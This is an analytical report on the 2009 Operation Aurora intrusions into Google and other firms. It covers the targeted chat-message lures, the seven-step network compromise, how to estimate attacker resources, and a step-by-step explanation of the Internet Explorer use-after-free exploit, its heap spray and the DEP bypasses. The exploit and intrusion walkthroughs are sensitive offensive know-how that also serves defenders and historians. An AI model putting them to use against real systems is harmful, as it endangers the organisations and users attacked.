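# The Internet Explorer Zero-Day and Targeted Messages Used in Operation Aurora

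## What happened, and how to judge an attacker from an attack

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions into Google and other American companies in the second half of 2009. The attackers sent chosen employees links to a web page that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser to install a remote-control program on the visitor's computer. From there, they worked through the company's network towards source code and other intellectual property. McAfee, an antivirus company, named the operation after a word in a file path the attackers had left in their malware. Investigators have published enough about the attack for an outsider to ask how many people and how much skill, time and money it took.

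### Discovery and disclosure

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009. The journalist Nicole Perlroth describes the discovery in *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends* (2021), which Literary Hub excerpted. An intern on the security team saw one of the company's newly installed alarms go off on a Monday afternoon, and the team at first suspected a stray employee. The activity moved from computer to computer, stopped for some hours the next day and resumed in the evening. Google called in Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, which traced the entry to employees in the Beijing office who had clicked a link in a chat message. About 250 Google employees eventually worked on the case. Much of this account rests on what Google staff remembered afterwards, so the order of events is more reliable than their opinions of how brilliant the intruder was.

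Adobe learned of the attacks on 2 January 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property*. Google went public ten days later. In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), its chief legal officer, David Drummond, reported that the attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but no message text. Drummond also disclosed that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of other activists, using phishing or malware on the users' own machines. That surveillance should not be counted as harm done by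 Aurora, because it was independent of the attack on Google.

On who was responsible, Google said only that the attack originated in China, while Perlroth points to a group under contract to the Chinese government that the US National Security Agency tracked as Legion Yankee.

The number of victims is less certain than the dates. Google's January announcement described other companies as "targeted", which need not mean that the attackers got in. Its post of 22 March, *A new approach to China: an update* (2010), described "more than twenty other U.S. companies" as victims. Alex Stamos was a partner at iSEC Partners, a security consultancy that investigated the attack for several of the companies. His *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (2010) put the number of companies that Google had notified at over 30 and added that later investigations had found over a hundred possible targets. Stamos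 warned that it was hard to tell how closely the attackers in those further cases were related to Google's attackers. Any estimate of the attackers' workforce is therefore uncertain too, because a group that handled twenty companies needed far fewer people than one that handled a hundred, and the hundred may not have been the work of one group.

### The chain in seven steps

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can misuse, and an *exploit* is the code that misuses it. A software maker repairs the flaw with a *patch*, an update that users install. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that someone attacks before a patch exists.

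Writers disagree about whether a flaw still counts as a zero-day once the software's maker knows about it. Stamos uses the term for flaws with no patch and no directions for mitigating them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses it for flaws that the vendor or the wider security community has not yet identified or mitigated, and lists attacks on reported but unpatched flaws as a separate technique. The Internet Explorer flaw used in Aurora falls between the two usages, because Microsoft had known of it since September 2009 but did not release a patch until 21 January 2010. Calling it a zero-day therefore does not show how hard it was to obtain.

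*Spear-phishing* means sending a deceptive message written for a chosen person, by email, instant message or social network. A *backdoor* is malicious software that lets an outsider control an infected computer; the one in Aurora became known as Hydraq. The attackers send it commands through a *command-and-control server*, a machine they run that also receives the stolen data.

Stamos found that the attacks generally followed one pattern, despite the diversity of the victims:

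1. The attacker deceives an employee, often in an overseas office, into visiting a malicious website.
2. The website uses a browser vulnerability to load custom malware onto the employee's computer.
3. The malware contacts a control server, probably through dynamic DNS, a service that lets the owner of an internet name quickly point it at a different machine.
4. The attacker gains wider rights on the company's Windows network, with login data stored on the infected machine or with a local administrator's account.
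5. The attacker tries to reach an Active Directory server, which manages the accounts of the whole Windows network, and to copy its password database for cracking there or elsewhere.
6. With the cracked passwords the attacker enters through the company's VPN, the gateway meant for staff who work remotely, or creates a fake user on it.
7. From here the attacks diverge. The attacker may take source code from the repository where programmers keep it, steal administrators' credentials for production systems, copy data that the victim hosts, or search internal websites for anything valuable.

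Only the second step requires an unpatched flaw. Steps four to six exploit the ordinary ways companies ran their Windows networks, and mostly require labour and patience. Stamos describes software that ran in the background of an infected machine until an administrator of the whole network logged in to it, then captured a scrambled form of the password for cracking. With that one credential, the attackers could copy the entire password database and work through it offline. They mixed their custom code with variants of standard rootkits, programs that hide malware from the computer's owner. Every victim that iSEC worked with already ran antivirus software across the company, but it did not stop the attackers from getting in or spreading.

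After the sixth step, the intruder can log in through the VPN as an apparent employee and no longer depends on the backdoor, so a company that finds and deletes Hydraq may still have the intruder inside its network. Analysts who study only the malware also see only a fraction of what the intruder did.

The pattern is a composite. Stamos does not name the victims or say how many there were, and some of the steps may not have taken place at Google. iSEC was also offering help to affected companies, which gave it some incentive to make the attackers seem formidable. That is more reason to doubt its adjectives than its list of steps, most of which describe familiar weaknesses that the victims could have corrected.

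### What an attacker spends

*Attacker resources* are the money, people, skill, time, intelligence and infrastructure available to an attacker. Intelligence means knowledge of the target, such as who works there, whom they trust and which machines hold the source code. Infrastructure means the servers, domain names and accounts the attackers use to run the operation. RAND's similar list includes funding, expertise, workforce size and infrastructure, and adds any access the attacker already has to the organisation, such as an accomplice on the staff.

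In *Categorizing Threat*, a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) graded attackers on personnel, knowledge and access. They left funding out of the grading because currency changes in value and a budget is hard to translate into ability. Instead, they treated it as a "multiplier" that can enhance the graded attributes. They also noted that a group that buys knowledge or access from outsiders may make itself easier to detect. Their definition of knowledge excludes purchased expertise.

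That exclusion is hard to apply to Aurora. An exploit behaves the same on the victim's computer whether the attackers wrote it or bought it, so an assessor cannot tell from the code alone which resource they used. Crediting them with both the money to buy the exploit and the expert to write it would count the exploit twice.

Because assessors can't determine an attacker's exact resources, they sort attackers into *capability tiers* based on what an attacker can put into one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the five tiers that RAND set out in 2024. They range from one person with limited professional expertise, several days and at most $1,000 to a thousand specialists with years to work, up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Each tier's budget ceiling is ten or a hundred times the one below it, so an estimate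 that is wrong by a factor of two or three often still falls in the right tier.

### Sophistication, resources and determination

Commentary on Aurora often confuses how advanced the tools were with how much money the attackers had and how determined they were to get in. This confusion explains part of the early dispute. Popular Science's *Chinese Attack on Google Among the Most Sophisticated Cyberattacks Ever, Experts Say* (2010) cites McAfee experts who ranked the attack above any seen outside the defence industry. Stamos thought none of its techniques were particularly novel, but was impressed by the attackers' skill, patience and tenacity.

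The word "sophisticated" deserves suspicion because the people who use it usually have a stake in it. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* explains that a company that has lost data would rather call the intruder highly skilled than admit a lapse, that an insurance claim looks better if the breach was beyond the victim's control, and that security firms attract attention with alarming discoveries. The British telecommunications company TalkTalk called a 2015 breach "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating the company's breaches that year arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The attack was impressive only because it succeeded, and success depends on the defender as much as on the attacker.

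The Belfer Center paper proposes replacing the label with an assessment of how the operators carried out particular tasks: where they got their tools and how they used them, how they communicated, what testing they did, how firmly they established themselves in a system, and how well they kept one operation from exposing another. It also considers the operators' speed, their mistakes and the scope of the mission. Each item can be high or low independently of the rest, so the result is a profile. This is more useful than a rank, though it still describes the operation and not how much money the operators had.

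An attacker's skill also doesn't always match their resources. STIX 2.0, a standard format in which security teams exchange information about attackers, has one scale for skill, in *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, and another for resources, in *6.2 Attack Resource Level*, which runs from a lone individual to a national government. It separates them because a brilliant attacker may have very little to spend, while a barely competent one may have a crime ring's resources. The argument for separating skill from tools is even stronger, since an attacker can acquire a tool without having its author's skill.

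Judging an attacker's determination takes different evidence from judging its skill. Security writers use "persistence" both for malware that survives attempts to remove it, which shows technical skill, and for operators who return after each failure, which shows resolve, so the Belfer Center paper warns against confusing the two. Duggan and colleagues measure willingness separately, by the consequences an attacker will accept, the secrecy it maintains and the time it will commit. In their eight-level grading, where level 1 is the most dangerous, a level 7 attacker has only novice knowledge but can commit months to years to an objective, while a level 4 attacker has expert knowledge of computers and commits weeks to months.

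The Sandia study also shows how easy it is to confuse these distinctions. Duggan and colleagues state that attackers with more technical staff will necessarily have more knowledge, yet their level 7 has tens of people with low knowledge and their level 6 has a handful with medium knowledge. They also tried the scheme on the flood of traffic that knocked Estonian websites offline in 2007. They inferred high stealth, and at least medium knowledge and access, largely because the attacks were effective against many well-protected targets. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, and instructions for taking part were circulating on Russian-language sites. An analysis of Aurora should avoid inferring capability from success in this way.

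Google's co-founder Sergey Brin reasoned more carefully, if Perlroth reports it correctly, but still drew his conclusion a little too quickly. He took the zero-day and the encrypted malware as signs of a highly trained, well-funded adversary, because he thought nobody would use up an Internet Explorer zero-day out of curiosity. An exploit loses much of its value once a victim discovers it, so its use is decent evidence that the attackers highly valued what Google held. It is weaker evidence that they were well funded, since a small group that had found the flaw itself could have made the same choice.

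### From the record to an estimate

A sounder procedure starts with the individual steps of the attack. The assessor reconstructs each step from the technical record and works out the least an attacker would have needed to carry it out, before asking what the whole campaign needed. Duggan and colleagues describe a related engineering method, attack tree analysis, which compares the events an adversary must bring about, and the parameters of each, with the adversary's capabilities.

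Working out the fewest resources an attacker would have needed gives only a minimum. The real attackers may have used much more, through caution, waste or habit, and the record rarely shows whether they did. The minimum also applies only to a particular target with particular defences. Duggan and colleagues concede that their weakest attacker may reach the same objective as their strongest, through luck, timing or an unprotected flaw, so an assessor has to state which defences the attacker faced.

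The links do not simply add up, either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that real campaigns chain several techniques, in sequence or in parallel, and an attacker who can manage each alone may not have the staff to manage them together. Other costs fall only once. Suppose the attackers spent F on things that served against every target, such as the exploit and the backdoor, and v on the research and hands-on work for each company. Then n companies cost them

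F + n × v.

If n was 100 rather than 20, the second term is five times as large and the first is unchanged. An expensive exploit can therefore still result in a low cost per victim, and the whole campaign can be expensive even if the exploit was cheap.

F also depends on who the attacker is. RAND points out that for states and other groups that maintain and reuse such capabilities, the marginal cost of one more attack is far below the cost of building everything from scratch. For example, it estimates that an exploit that runs code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A newcomer would have to spend that sum, whereas an agency with a stock of exploits could use one it already has. Both figures are legitimate, since the full cost shows who could enter the field and the marginal cost shows how often those already in it can afford to attack.

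## How selected employees were brought to the malicious page

The attackers had to get an employee to open a web page they controlled, because the browser exploit did nothing until someone on a vulnerable Windows computer visited it, as McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* (2010) explains. According to press accounts from early 2010, the attackers chose staff with access to valuable data, found out who their friends were, took over the friends' social network accounts and sent the staff a link.

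The evidence for these steps is uneven. A Google security manager publicly confirmed that the attackers researched employees and that the link came from a trusted sender. The claim that they took over friends' accounts comes from experts whom the press did not name and from fairly general remarks by a security company.

### Friends as a way in

The fullest account is Joseph Menn's Financial Times article of 25 January 2010, which a blogger reprinted in Microsoft's *More on Google and the cyberattacks* (2010). Menn reported that the attackers selected employees of Google, Adobe and other companies who had access to proprietary data, then broke into the social network accounts of those employees' friends, because people are more likely to click on a link from someone they know.

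Of the three sources Menn named, only George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, spoke about how the attackers approached employees. He said the attackers looked through a target's friends for a "secondary person" to go after first. Menn did not name a source for the claim that they had taken over the friends' accounts. Of the other two named sources, Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks had studied the attack code, and Sam Curry of RSA, another security firm, gave businesses a general warning.

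Kurtz was more careful elsewhere. In iTnews' *Hackers ran detailed reconnaissance on Google employees*, he said McAfee saw more advance research than usual "in this case", but he was "speaking generically" when he described the method of working through secondary parties. He told Datamation's *McAfee Explorer Flaw Led to Attacks on Google* that McAfee "suspected" the attackers had picked people who probably had access to intellectual property. He did not describe a hijacked account that McAfee had examined in any of these remarks. The claim about data access is therefore McAfee's inference, and much of the claim about friends probably is too.

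Heather Adkins, Google's information security manager, helped run the company's investigation and spoke about the attack in June 2010 at the annual conference of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. She said the attackers began by researching specific Google employees, drawing much of their information from what the employees had posted on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and other social networks. The attackers then set up a web server with a fake photo site, and an employee received a link to it from someone they trusted.

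It is unclear how the attackers came to write under a trusted name. They may have broken into the friend's account or opened a new one that looked like it. A real account is more convincing because the employee already has it as a contact, but using it takes an extra break-in. A takeover is plausible but not established, and an estimate of the attackers' effort should allow for it.

The Microsoft blogger could not see why anyone would go to so much trouble for what looked like a spam run, since spammers need to reach tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The Aurora attackers needed very few clicks at each company, and every extra recipient was another person who might report the message. If each recipient clicks with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k recipients clicks is

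1 − (1 − p)^k.

If, purely for illustration, 5% of employees click on a stranger's link and 30% click on a friend's, an attacker needs 35 messages from strangers, but only five from friends, for an 83% chance of at least one click. Researching employees' friends therefore lets the attacker send fewer messages, which makes the attack less likely to be noticed. This fits Adkins's remark that the attackers used such attacks very sparingly, against chosen systems.

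### The message to Google's staff in China

The best-documented case is Google's. The theft began with a single instant message to a Google employee in China, according to John Markoff's April 2010 New York Times article, *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*. When the employee clicked on the link in the message, the intruders gained access to the employee's computer. From there, they reached the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and eventually the repository that held the source code of Gaia, the system that checks users' passwords across Google's services.

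Markoff's source was one person with direct knowledge of the investigation, who spoke anonymously. Google's executives declined to comment. A later version of the article, which Microsoft's *More details on the Google cyberattack* excerpts at length, drops the word "single" and adds that the employee was using Microsoft's Messenger program.

Two other accounts also describe instant messaging as the channel, so the claim does not rest on one anonymous source. Kurtz had told Menn in January that the attackers used one of the most popular instant messaging programs, though he did not say which one or at which company. Perlroth writes in Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google* that the Beijing employees were using an outside Microsoft chat service to talk to colleagues, partners and clients, and that each had clicked on a link attached to the same three-word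 message, which told the reader to kill themselves.

Perlroth describes several employees clicking, whereas the first version of Markoff's article described a single message to one employee. Both could be true, because Markoff's source may have been describing only the click that led to the theft of Gaia. The crude insult in Perlroth's version is harder to explain. It seems an odd choice for attackers who had carefully researched whom an employee trusts, although it might pass as a joke between friends, and a startled reader might click to find out what it meant. If both Adkins and Perlroth are right, the attackers put their effort into choosing the sender and almost none into the text. The trusted sender is the more reliable of the two details, because Adkins spoke within months of the attack and Perlroth's book came out in 2021.

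Less evidence shows that the attackers also sent links by email. De Maesschalck (2010), in *Chinese cyber attackers used zero-day IE flaw*, reported that employees of at least three companies received links by email and instant message, but this is a second-hand summary. Symantec (2010), another antivirus company, thought the "most likely" route was email to high-level employees. It presented this as a potential scenario that matched how targeted attacks had usually worked for years, and did not describe an actual email from the December attack.

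### Overseas offices and the staff directory

As with Google, the attack also started abroad at other companies. Stamos wrote that many of the companies traced a large portion of their infected workstations to an overseas office. The attackers seemed to prefer reaching employees through social networks and chat. Stamos gave no figures, but his account deserves more weight than Kurtz's general remarks because he was summarizing first-hand investigative work.

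Stamos advised companies to work out which internal systems their remote offices needed and to block their access to the rest. This suggests why a remote office was a good entry point. If it can reach most of the company's network, an attacker gains nearly as much from compromising a junior employee's computer there as from compromising a developer's at headquarters.

At Google, the employee who clicked the link apparently lacked access to the Gaia code, since the intruders still had to break into the developers' computers to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attackers selected people who had access to proprietary data. They may have chosen their first target for being easy to approach and looked for people with valuable access afterwards.

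Accounts differ on how the intruders found those people. Markoff reported that they seemed to know the names of the Gaia developers. They also had access to Moma, an internal Google directory with details of each employee's work, and may have used it to find specific people. Markoff did not say when they got that access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program* took the story to mean that the attackers had researched the developers in detail before the attack. The blogger at Microsoft concluded that they got access to the directory after the break-in, when they could use the first employee's credentials to look around. Both were interpreting Markoff's article and had no separate evidence.

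The blogger's order is more likely because Moma was an internal system. An outsider needed either a foothold in the network or help from an employee to use it, and Perlroth reports that the investigators soon ruled out an insider. An earlier, undetected break-in could also have supplied the names. Markoff writes that investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years at another prominent Silicon Valley company, but reports nothing similar about Google.

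The effort the attack required depends on when the attackers identified the Gaia developers. If they opened Moma after the first click, they could look the developers up there. If they already had the names, someone had gathered them earlier, perhaps through another intrusion that should also be counted. A minimum estimate should assume whichever order took less work.

Fred Chang, a former research director of the US National Security Agency, proposed that the operation had begun with espionage and data collection, according to OpenNet Initiative's *How The Hackers Took Google* (2010). Chang said he had no inside knowledge, so his theory should not count as evidence that it began that way.

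### Whether the attackers also used PDF files

Investigators disagreed about whether all the victims had been attacked in the same way. On 12 January 2010, the day of Google's announcement, VeriSign's security lab iDefense reported that the attackers had emailed malicious PDF files. *McAfee Says Cyber-attack Details Point to IE Security Vulnerability* (Prince, 2010) reports that iDefense relied on unnamed sources familiar with the attack. iDefense also saw a link to a July 2009 campaign in which attackers had emailed 100 technology companies and exploited a zero-day in the PDF program Adobe Reader. The code samples from the two attacks differed, but they contacted servers with nearly adjacent internet addresses. iDefense thought the two attacks might be one and that the victims might have been compromised since July.

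Two days later McAfee identified the Internet Explorer flaw. Krebs on Security (2010) reported Kurtz's statement that McAfee had so far found no evidence that a Reader vulnerability played any part, though he allowed that the attackers might have used routes nobody had yet discovered. iDefense then withdrew its claim, saying there were no confirmed instances of attackers using an Adobe vulnerability in these attacks, according to iTnews' *iDefense retracts claims made on Adobe's involvement in cyber attacks*.

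iDefense's retraction means its statement can't be relied on, but doesn't prove that there were no malicious PDFs. Dmitri Alperovitch, McAfee's head of threat research, told Keizer (2010), in *Hackers Used IE Zero-Day, Not PDF, in China-Google Attacks*, that the Internet Explorer exploit was the only one in all the malware his team had studied. But McAfee had not worked with every victim, and iDefense put the total at 33. McAfee's finding is therefore weak evidence about the companies it didn't help, though it is good evidence about those it did.

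Adobe and Microsoft each had an interest in which software was blamed for the attacks. Adobe, itself a victim, said it had found no evidence that the attackers got in through its products. Microsoft's Mike Reavey called Internet Explorer "one of several attack mechanisms", which spread the blame beyond the browser. Dark Reading's *Attackers Employed IE Zero-Day Against Google, Others* reports both statements and cites unnamed sources who spoke of infected PDF and Excel files. Adobe's security director, Brad Arkin, added that the latest versions of Reader and Acrobat had no publicly known vulnerabilities. But Adobe had released those versions on 12 January, so his statement did not show whether the versions employees were running in December were vulnerable.

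Symantec had firmer evidence of a malicious PDF, but from an earlier attack. In July 2009, five months before Google noticed anything, it saw a PDF exploit a flaw in Adobe's Acrobat, Reader and Flash Player to install an earlier version of the Hydraq backdoor. This attack was quite possibly part of the July campaign that iDefense had described. For the later attack, Symantec wrote only that the attackers had "reportedly" used the same flaw, which Adobe had patched by then. In *Clearing some things up about Adobe* (2010), an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, recalled seeing this group use malicious PDFs before, but nobody had produced one from the later attack.

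Stamos's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. In mid-February, weeks after McAfee and Adobe had made their statements, he wrote that all the known attacks had begun with flaws in Internet Explorer or Adobe Acrobat. His firm's clients may have included companies whose cases McAfee never saw. But Stamos did not say which victims were attacked through the Acrobat flaw, or when, and another group may have carried out some of the attacks. Investigators at other companies also told Markoff that the intrusions differed significantly, for example in the software the attackers used.

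These accounts are compatible if the attackers used PDFs in July and mostly the browser flaw in December, while also using an Acrobat exploit against some victims McAfee did not see. Only the browser flaw is confirmed for the attack on Google and the companies that McAfee helped, so an estimate of that attack should include one zero-day. If the estimate covers a campaign that began in July, it should include a second, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that the same people carried out the July and December attacks.

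### What the approach demanded

This part of the attack was cheap. The attackers could read public profiles and open chat accounts for free, and a fake photo site needs only a small server and a domain name. Adkins described the infrastructure behind such attacks as very small, and said that most stages of the attack on Google, including deceiving the employee, were very common.

The attackers had to find suitable employees, work out whom they trusted, obtain or imitate a friend's account, and wait for a click. They had to repeat most of this work for each company. An attacker who sends only a handful of messages also needs patience, because some will fail and the attacker must start again with another friend.

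To pass as a friend of someone in the Beijing office, an attacker would probably have needed fluent Chinese, at least if the employee wrote back. A group in China would already have had fluent speakers, while a criminal gang from elsewhere would have had to recruit one, although a three-word message would have required much less fluency. The attackers also needed enough English to read the profiles of American staff and navigate an American company's internal pages.

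Bringing employees to the page did not require an intelligence service. A message from a friend is hard to stop because employees have good reasons to trust their friends, and an attacker can exploit that trust with a few days of reading and one stolen password. Menn's unnamed experts thought the evidence pointed to a government-sponsored effort, and that only large spy agencies and perhaps a few of the most advanced companies could have withstood it, but that is a judgement about how hard the attack was to stop.

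## How the Internet Explorer flaw let a web page run code

An employee who clicked the link opened a page containing a script, a small program that the browser runs while it displays the page. Browsers routinely run scripts from unknown sources, so browser makers confine each script to its own page, where it can change text or pictures but cannot install software. The script in Aurora bypassed this limit by exploiting a mistake in how Internet Explorer managed memory. The attackers' code then ran on the computer with the same rights as the employee.

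### Pointers and old keys

When Internet Explorer opens a page, it builds an object for each element, such as a paragraph, a button or an image. The objects form a tree, called the Document Object Model, that matches the structure of the page. Each object takes up a block of memory at a numbered address. A *pointer* is a stored copy of that address, which the browser uses to find the object.

A script can delete an element from the tree. The browser then frees the element's block of memory and may soon use it for something else. This is safe only if no part of the browser still has a pointer to the block, so the browser counts the pointers to each object and frees the block when the count falls to zero. If a programmer forgets to count one of them, the browser can free a block too early and use it later, an error called a *use-after-free*.

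Internet Explorer could free the memory that held an object but keep a pointer to it. A malicious web page could then fill that memory with its own data, including an address of its choosing. When the browser next used the old pointer, it treated the page's data as the original object and ran the code at that address.

When the browser looks for a page element's data in memory it has already released, it usually finds something unrelated and crashes. To exploit this, an attacker has to claim that memory after the browser releases it and before the browser uses it again, and fill it with data that leads the browser to run the attacker's code.

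### From a deleted image to the attackers' code

The flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2010-0249, and NIST's *CVE-2010-0249 Detail* classifies it as a use-after-free. The day after its first warning, Microsoft described it as a script copying a page element, releasing it and later referring to it.

Geoff Chappell, an independent reverse engineer who works out what programs do from their compiled code, gives a fuller explanation in *Operation Aurora*. When something happens on a page, such as an image finishing loading, the browser creates an event object to describe it, with a pointer to the element concerned. When a script copied the event object, Internet Explorer copied the pointer too but did not add the new pointer to the count. If the script then deleted the element, the count could reach zero while the copied event still pointed to the freed block of memory.

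Chappell dates the mistake to version 5.50 of the browser's page-drawing library, the first in which a script could copy an event and keep the copy. The flaw had therefore existed for nearly ten years. The bulletin that Microsoft (2010) issued with the patch is consistent with this date, since it lists versions 6, 7 and 8 as affected by this flaw and version 5.01 as unaffected.

Symantec took the exploit apart once the code was public. In words, it ran as follows:

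1. The script arrives lightly scrambled. It unscrambles itself and fills a large part of the browser's memory with the attackers' data.
2. It creates 200 comment elements, which are invisible on the page, and puts three letters of text in each.
3. An image on the page finishes loading, which creates an event. The script saves a copy of the event.
4. The script deletes the image. The browser frees the image's memory, but the saved event still has its pointer.
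5. Fifty milliseconds later, the script gives all 200 comments new text. The browser has to store this text somewhere, and some of it is likely to land in the memory that the image has just vacated.
6. The script asks the saved event which element it came from. The browser follows the old pointer, finds the attackers' text in place of the image's data and treats it as an address. It goes to that address and ends up running the attackers' code.

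Chappell found that almost any element, not just an image, and almost any event could trigger the bug, even on a blank page, so an employee could not have spotted the danger by looking at the page.

### The heap spray

The last step works only if the attackers' code is at the address, and a script cannot look up where the browser has put its data. The attackers solved this problem with a *heap spray*. The heap is the part of memory where a program stores data as it runs, and they filled so much of it that a rough guess at the address was good enough.

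Chappell counted 200 blocks of one megabyte each. Windows tends to allocate this memory from low addresses upwards, and the address the attackers chose is about 193 megabytes from the bottom, so the blocks would normally reach it.

Each block was almost all filler, with a short program at the end. The filler repeated one pattern that worked both as an address and as machine instructions. The address pointed back into the sprayed memory. The instructions had no meaningful effect, so the processor could start almost anywhere in the filler and continue until it reached the program.

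None of this was new. Symantec called the heap spray well known, and CIO's *New exploit technique nullifies major Windows defense* credits the researcher Berend-Jan Wever with helping to popularise it in 2005.

The short program downloaded a disguised file from the attackers' server, decoded it and ran it. It also tried to restart Internet Explorer, presumably so that the employee would not notice the crash. Chappell doubted that the restart was reliable.

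### Symantec's test and the question of reliability

Symantec's analyst checked the explanation by changing the value that the script writes over the deleted image. The new value could not be a valid address, because it fell in memory reserved for the core of the operating system. Internet Explorer crashed at the instruction that tried to use the address, and the processor held the analyst's value. This is good evidence that whoever wrote the page controlled where the browser went next. With the original value, the browser went to the sprayed memory and ran the attackers' code.

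Symantec concluded that the exploit was dangerous and had delivered malware successfully, but that it did not seem "very stable or reliable". But in *Reports of DEP being bypassed*, from 20 January 2010, Microsoft engineers rated the public exploit code as "consistently reliable" on Internet Explorer 6. Microsoft (2010) also judged in its monthly bulletin summary that consistent exploit code was likely for this flaw.

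The browser version may explain the difference. Symantec did not say which version it tested, and Chappell found that the exploit worked very well on version 6 but only rarely on version 7 or later. He traced this to step five, in which the attackers' text has to fill the memory that the image had occupied. In version 6, the page-drawing library kept a private area for small blocks. Little else used this area, so the image's old block was very likely still free 50 milliseconds later. From version 7, the library shared its memory with the rest of the browser, and another component often took the block first.

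Nobody published a success rate for the attackers' exploit on victims' machines. For Internet Explorer 6, Microsoft's rating and Chappell's experiments are stronger evidence than Symantec's general remark. It is therefore reasonable to assume, when making an estimate, that the attackers gained access to the computers of most employees who opened the page in that version.

### Signs of how well the attackers understood the flaw

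Chappell thought the attackers had little idea why part of their exploit worked. The best way to refill a freed block of memory is usually to request one of the same size. The freed block was 48 bytes in most versions of the browser, but the script wrote 84 bytes each time. The chosen address was also slightly misaligned, which looked to him like a harmless coding error.

Neither mistake stopped the exploit on Internet Explorer 6, because the method relies on brute force. An attacker who floods memory with addresses, and covers the memory they point to with filler, does not need to know exactly what data the browser would normally read. Someone who had learned the general method from earlier exploits could have applied it to a new use-after-free bug without studying the browser's internals.

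The short program at the end of each block tried to restart the browser by calling a function that Microsoft had reduced to an empty stub in Internet Explorer 7. Chappell concluded that someone had written the program either specifically for version 6 or before version 7 existed. If the code was old, the attackers had reused or borrowed part of their exploit and had done less new work than it appears.

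These conclusions depend on one sample. Chappell worked from a script that someone had posted on a malware-analysis website without a stated source, and he warned that it could have been any code from anywhere. The link to Aurora is more credible because Microsoft engineers wrote on 15 January that samples of the exploit used in the attacks had become public that day. The sample is probably genuine, but the attackers may have had other versions.

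### The protections on newer computers

By late 2009, Microsoft had added three protections relevant to this kind of attack. *Data Execution Prevention* (DEP), introduced in a 2004 update to Windows XP, stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. The browser stored the sprayed blocks as data, so with DEP on, the attack would end in a crash. But Microsoft left DEP off by default in versions of Internet Explorer before 8. Some browser add-ons could not run with it, and Chappell notes that an older version of Microsoft's own documentation viewer would not start.

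Microsoft introduced *Address Space Layout Randomization* (ASLR) with Windows Vista. ASLR makes DEP harder to bypass by loading program code at unpredictable addresses. When DEP stops attackers from running their own code, they can often piece together what they need from code already in the browser's libraries, but they have to know where the libraries are. Attackers could rely on fixed addresses on Windows XP but had to guess them on Vista.

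The original exploit did not use library code in this way, so Chappell objected when Microsoft's bulletin mentioned ASLR as a defence, arguing that it could hinder variants of the attack but was irrelevant to this one.

Internet Explorer 7 on Vista came with a sandbox called Protected Mode. Microsoft explained that attackers who hijacked a browser running in it might be able to read data, but could not install programs or change system settings. To install a lasting backdoor, the attackers would have needed a way out of the sandbox, most likely a second exploit. Internet Explorer had no sandbox on Windows XP, so a single exploit gave the attackers complete control of the machine if the employee had administrator rights.

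Microsoft published one table of the risk on 15 January 2010 and another on 20 January, which it revised two days later.

| Browser and Windows version | Microsoft, 15 January | Microsoft, 20 January, as revised on 22 January |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 on Windows 2000 | Exploitable | Not listed |
| Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP | Exploitable; the current exploit runs code | Public exploit is consistently reliable |
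| Internet Explorer 7 on Windows XP | Potentially exploitable; differences in memory layout defeat the current exploit | Private test exploit is probably consistently reliable |
| Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista | Protected Mode stops the current exploit | Private test exploit probably runs reliably, but only inside the sandbox |
| Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP | DEP, on by default with Service Pack 3, stops the exploit | Commercial exploit runs code with DEP on |
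| Internet Explorer 8 on Windows Vista or Windows 7 | Protected Mode and DEP stop the exploit | No known exploit; a modified one would run limited code in the sandbox in 1% of attempts and crash the browser in 99% |

Both tables cover what was technically possible, but the real attacks were narrower in scope. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 979352 Released* (2010) reported on 14 January that the company had seen only limited, targeted attacks on Internet Explorer 6. By 20 January the number of attacks had grown, but Microsoft was still seeing only limited, targeted attacks on version 6, and the samples it received from other security companies matched this. Microsoft had an interest in persuading customers to move to its newer browsers, but DShield's *Exploit code available for CVE-2010-0249* (2010) also found that the public exploit worked on version 6 and did not run code on version 7 or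 8 with DEP on.

### How the reassurance about DEP failed

On 15 January, Microsoft advised users to upgrade the browser, turn on DEP or do both. Within a week, outsiders had cast doubt on this advice. In *Advisory 979352 Update for Monday January 18*, Bryant (2010) passed on reports that researchers had made the exploit work on Internet Explorer 7 under both Windows XP and Vista, though Microsoft could not yet confirm them. According to Dark Reading's *Aurora Exploit Retooled To Bypass Internet Explorer's DEP Security*, the security company VUPEN claimed that DEP did not stop the exploit and that the only remedy was to turn off JavaScript, the language of the exploit's script.

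On 19 January Microsoft heard of a commercial exploit that got past DEP. Its seller, whom Microsoft did not name, had supplied it to a limited number of large security companies and government response teams. By 22 January Microsoft's engineers had confirmed that it ran code in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP with DEP enabled, the combination they had listed as protected a week earlier. The CERT Coordination Center was more cautious in *Microsoft Internet Explorer HTML object memory corruption vulnerability* (2010), advising users to combine DEP with other measures and not to treat it as a complete workaround.

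Bypassing DEP was not a new idea either. Sotirov and Dowd (2008) had argued that Vista's memory protections were particularly ineffective in browsers. One of their methods used components of .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, to create runnable memory at a predictable address, which defeated both DEP and ASLR. Microsoft announced a defence against this method in *Released build of Internet Explorer 8 blocks Dowd/Sotirov ASLR+DEP .NET bypass* (2009).

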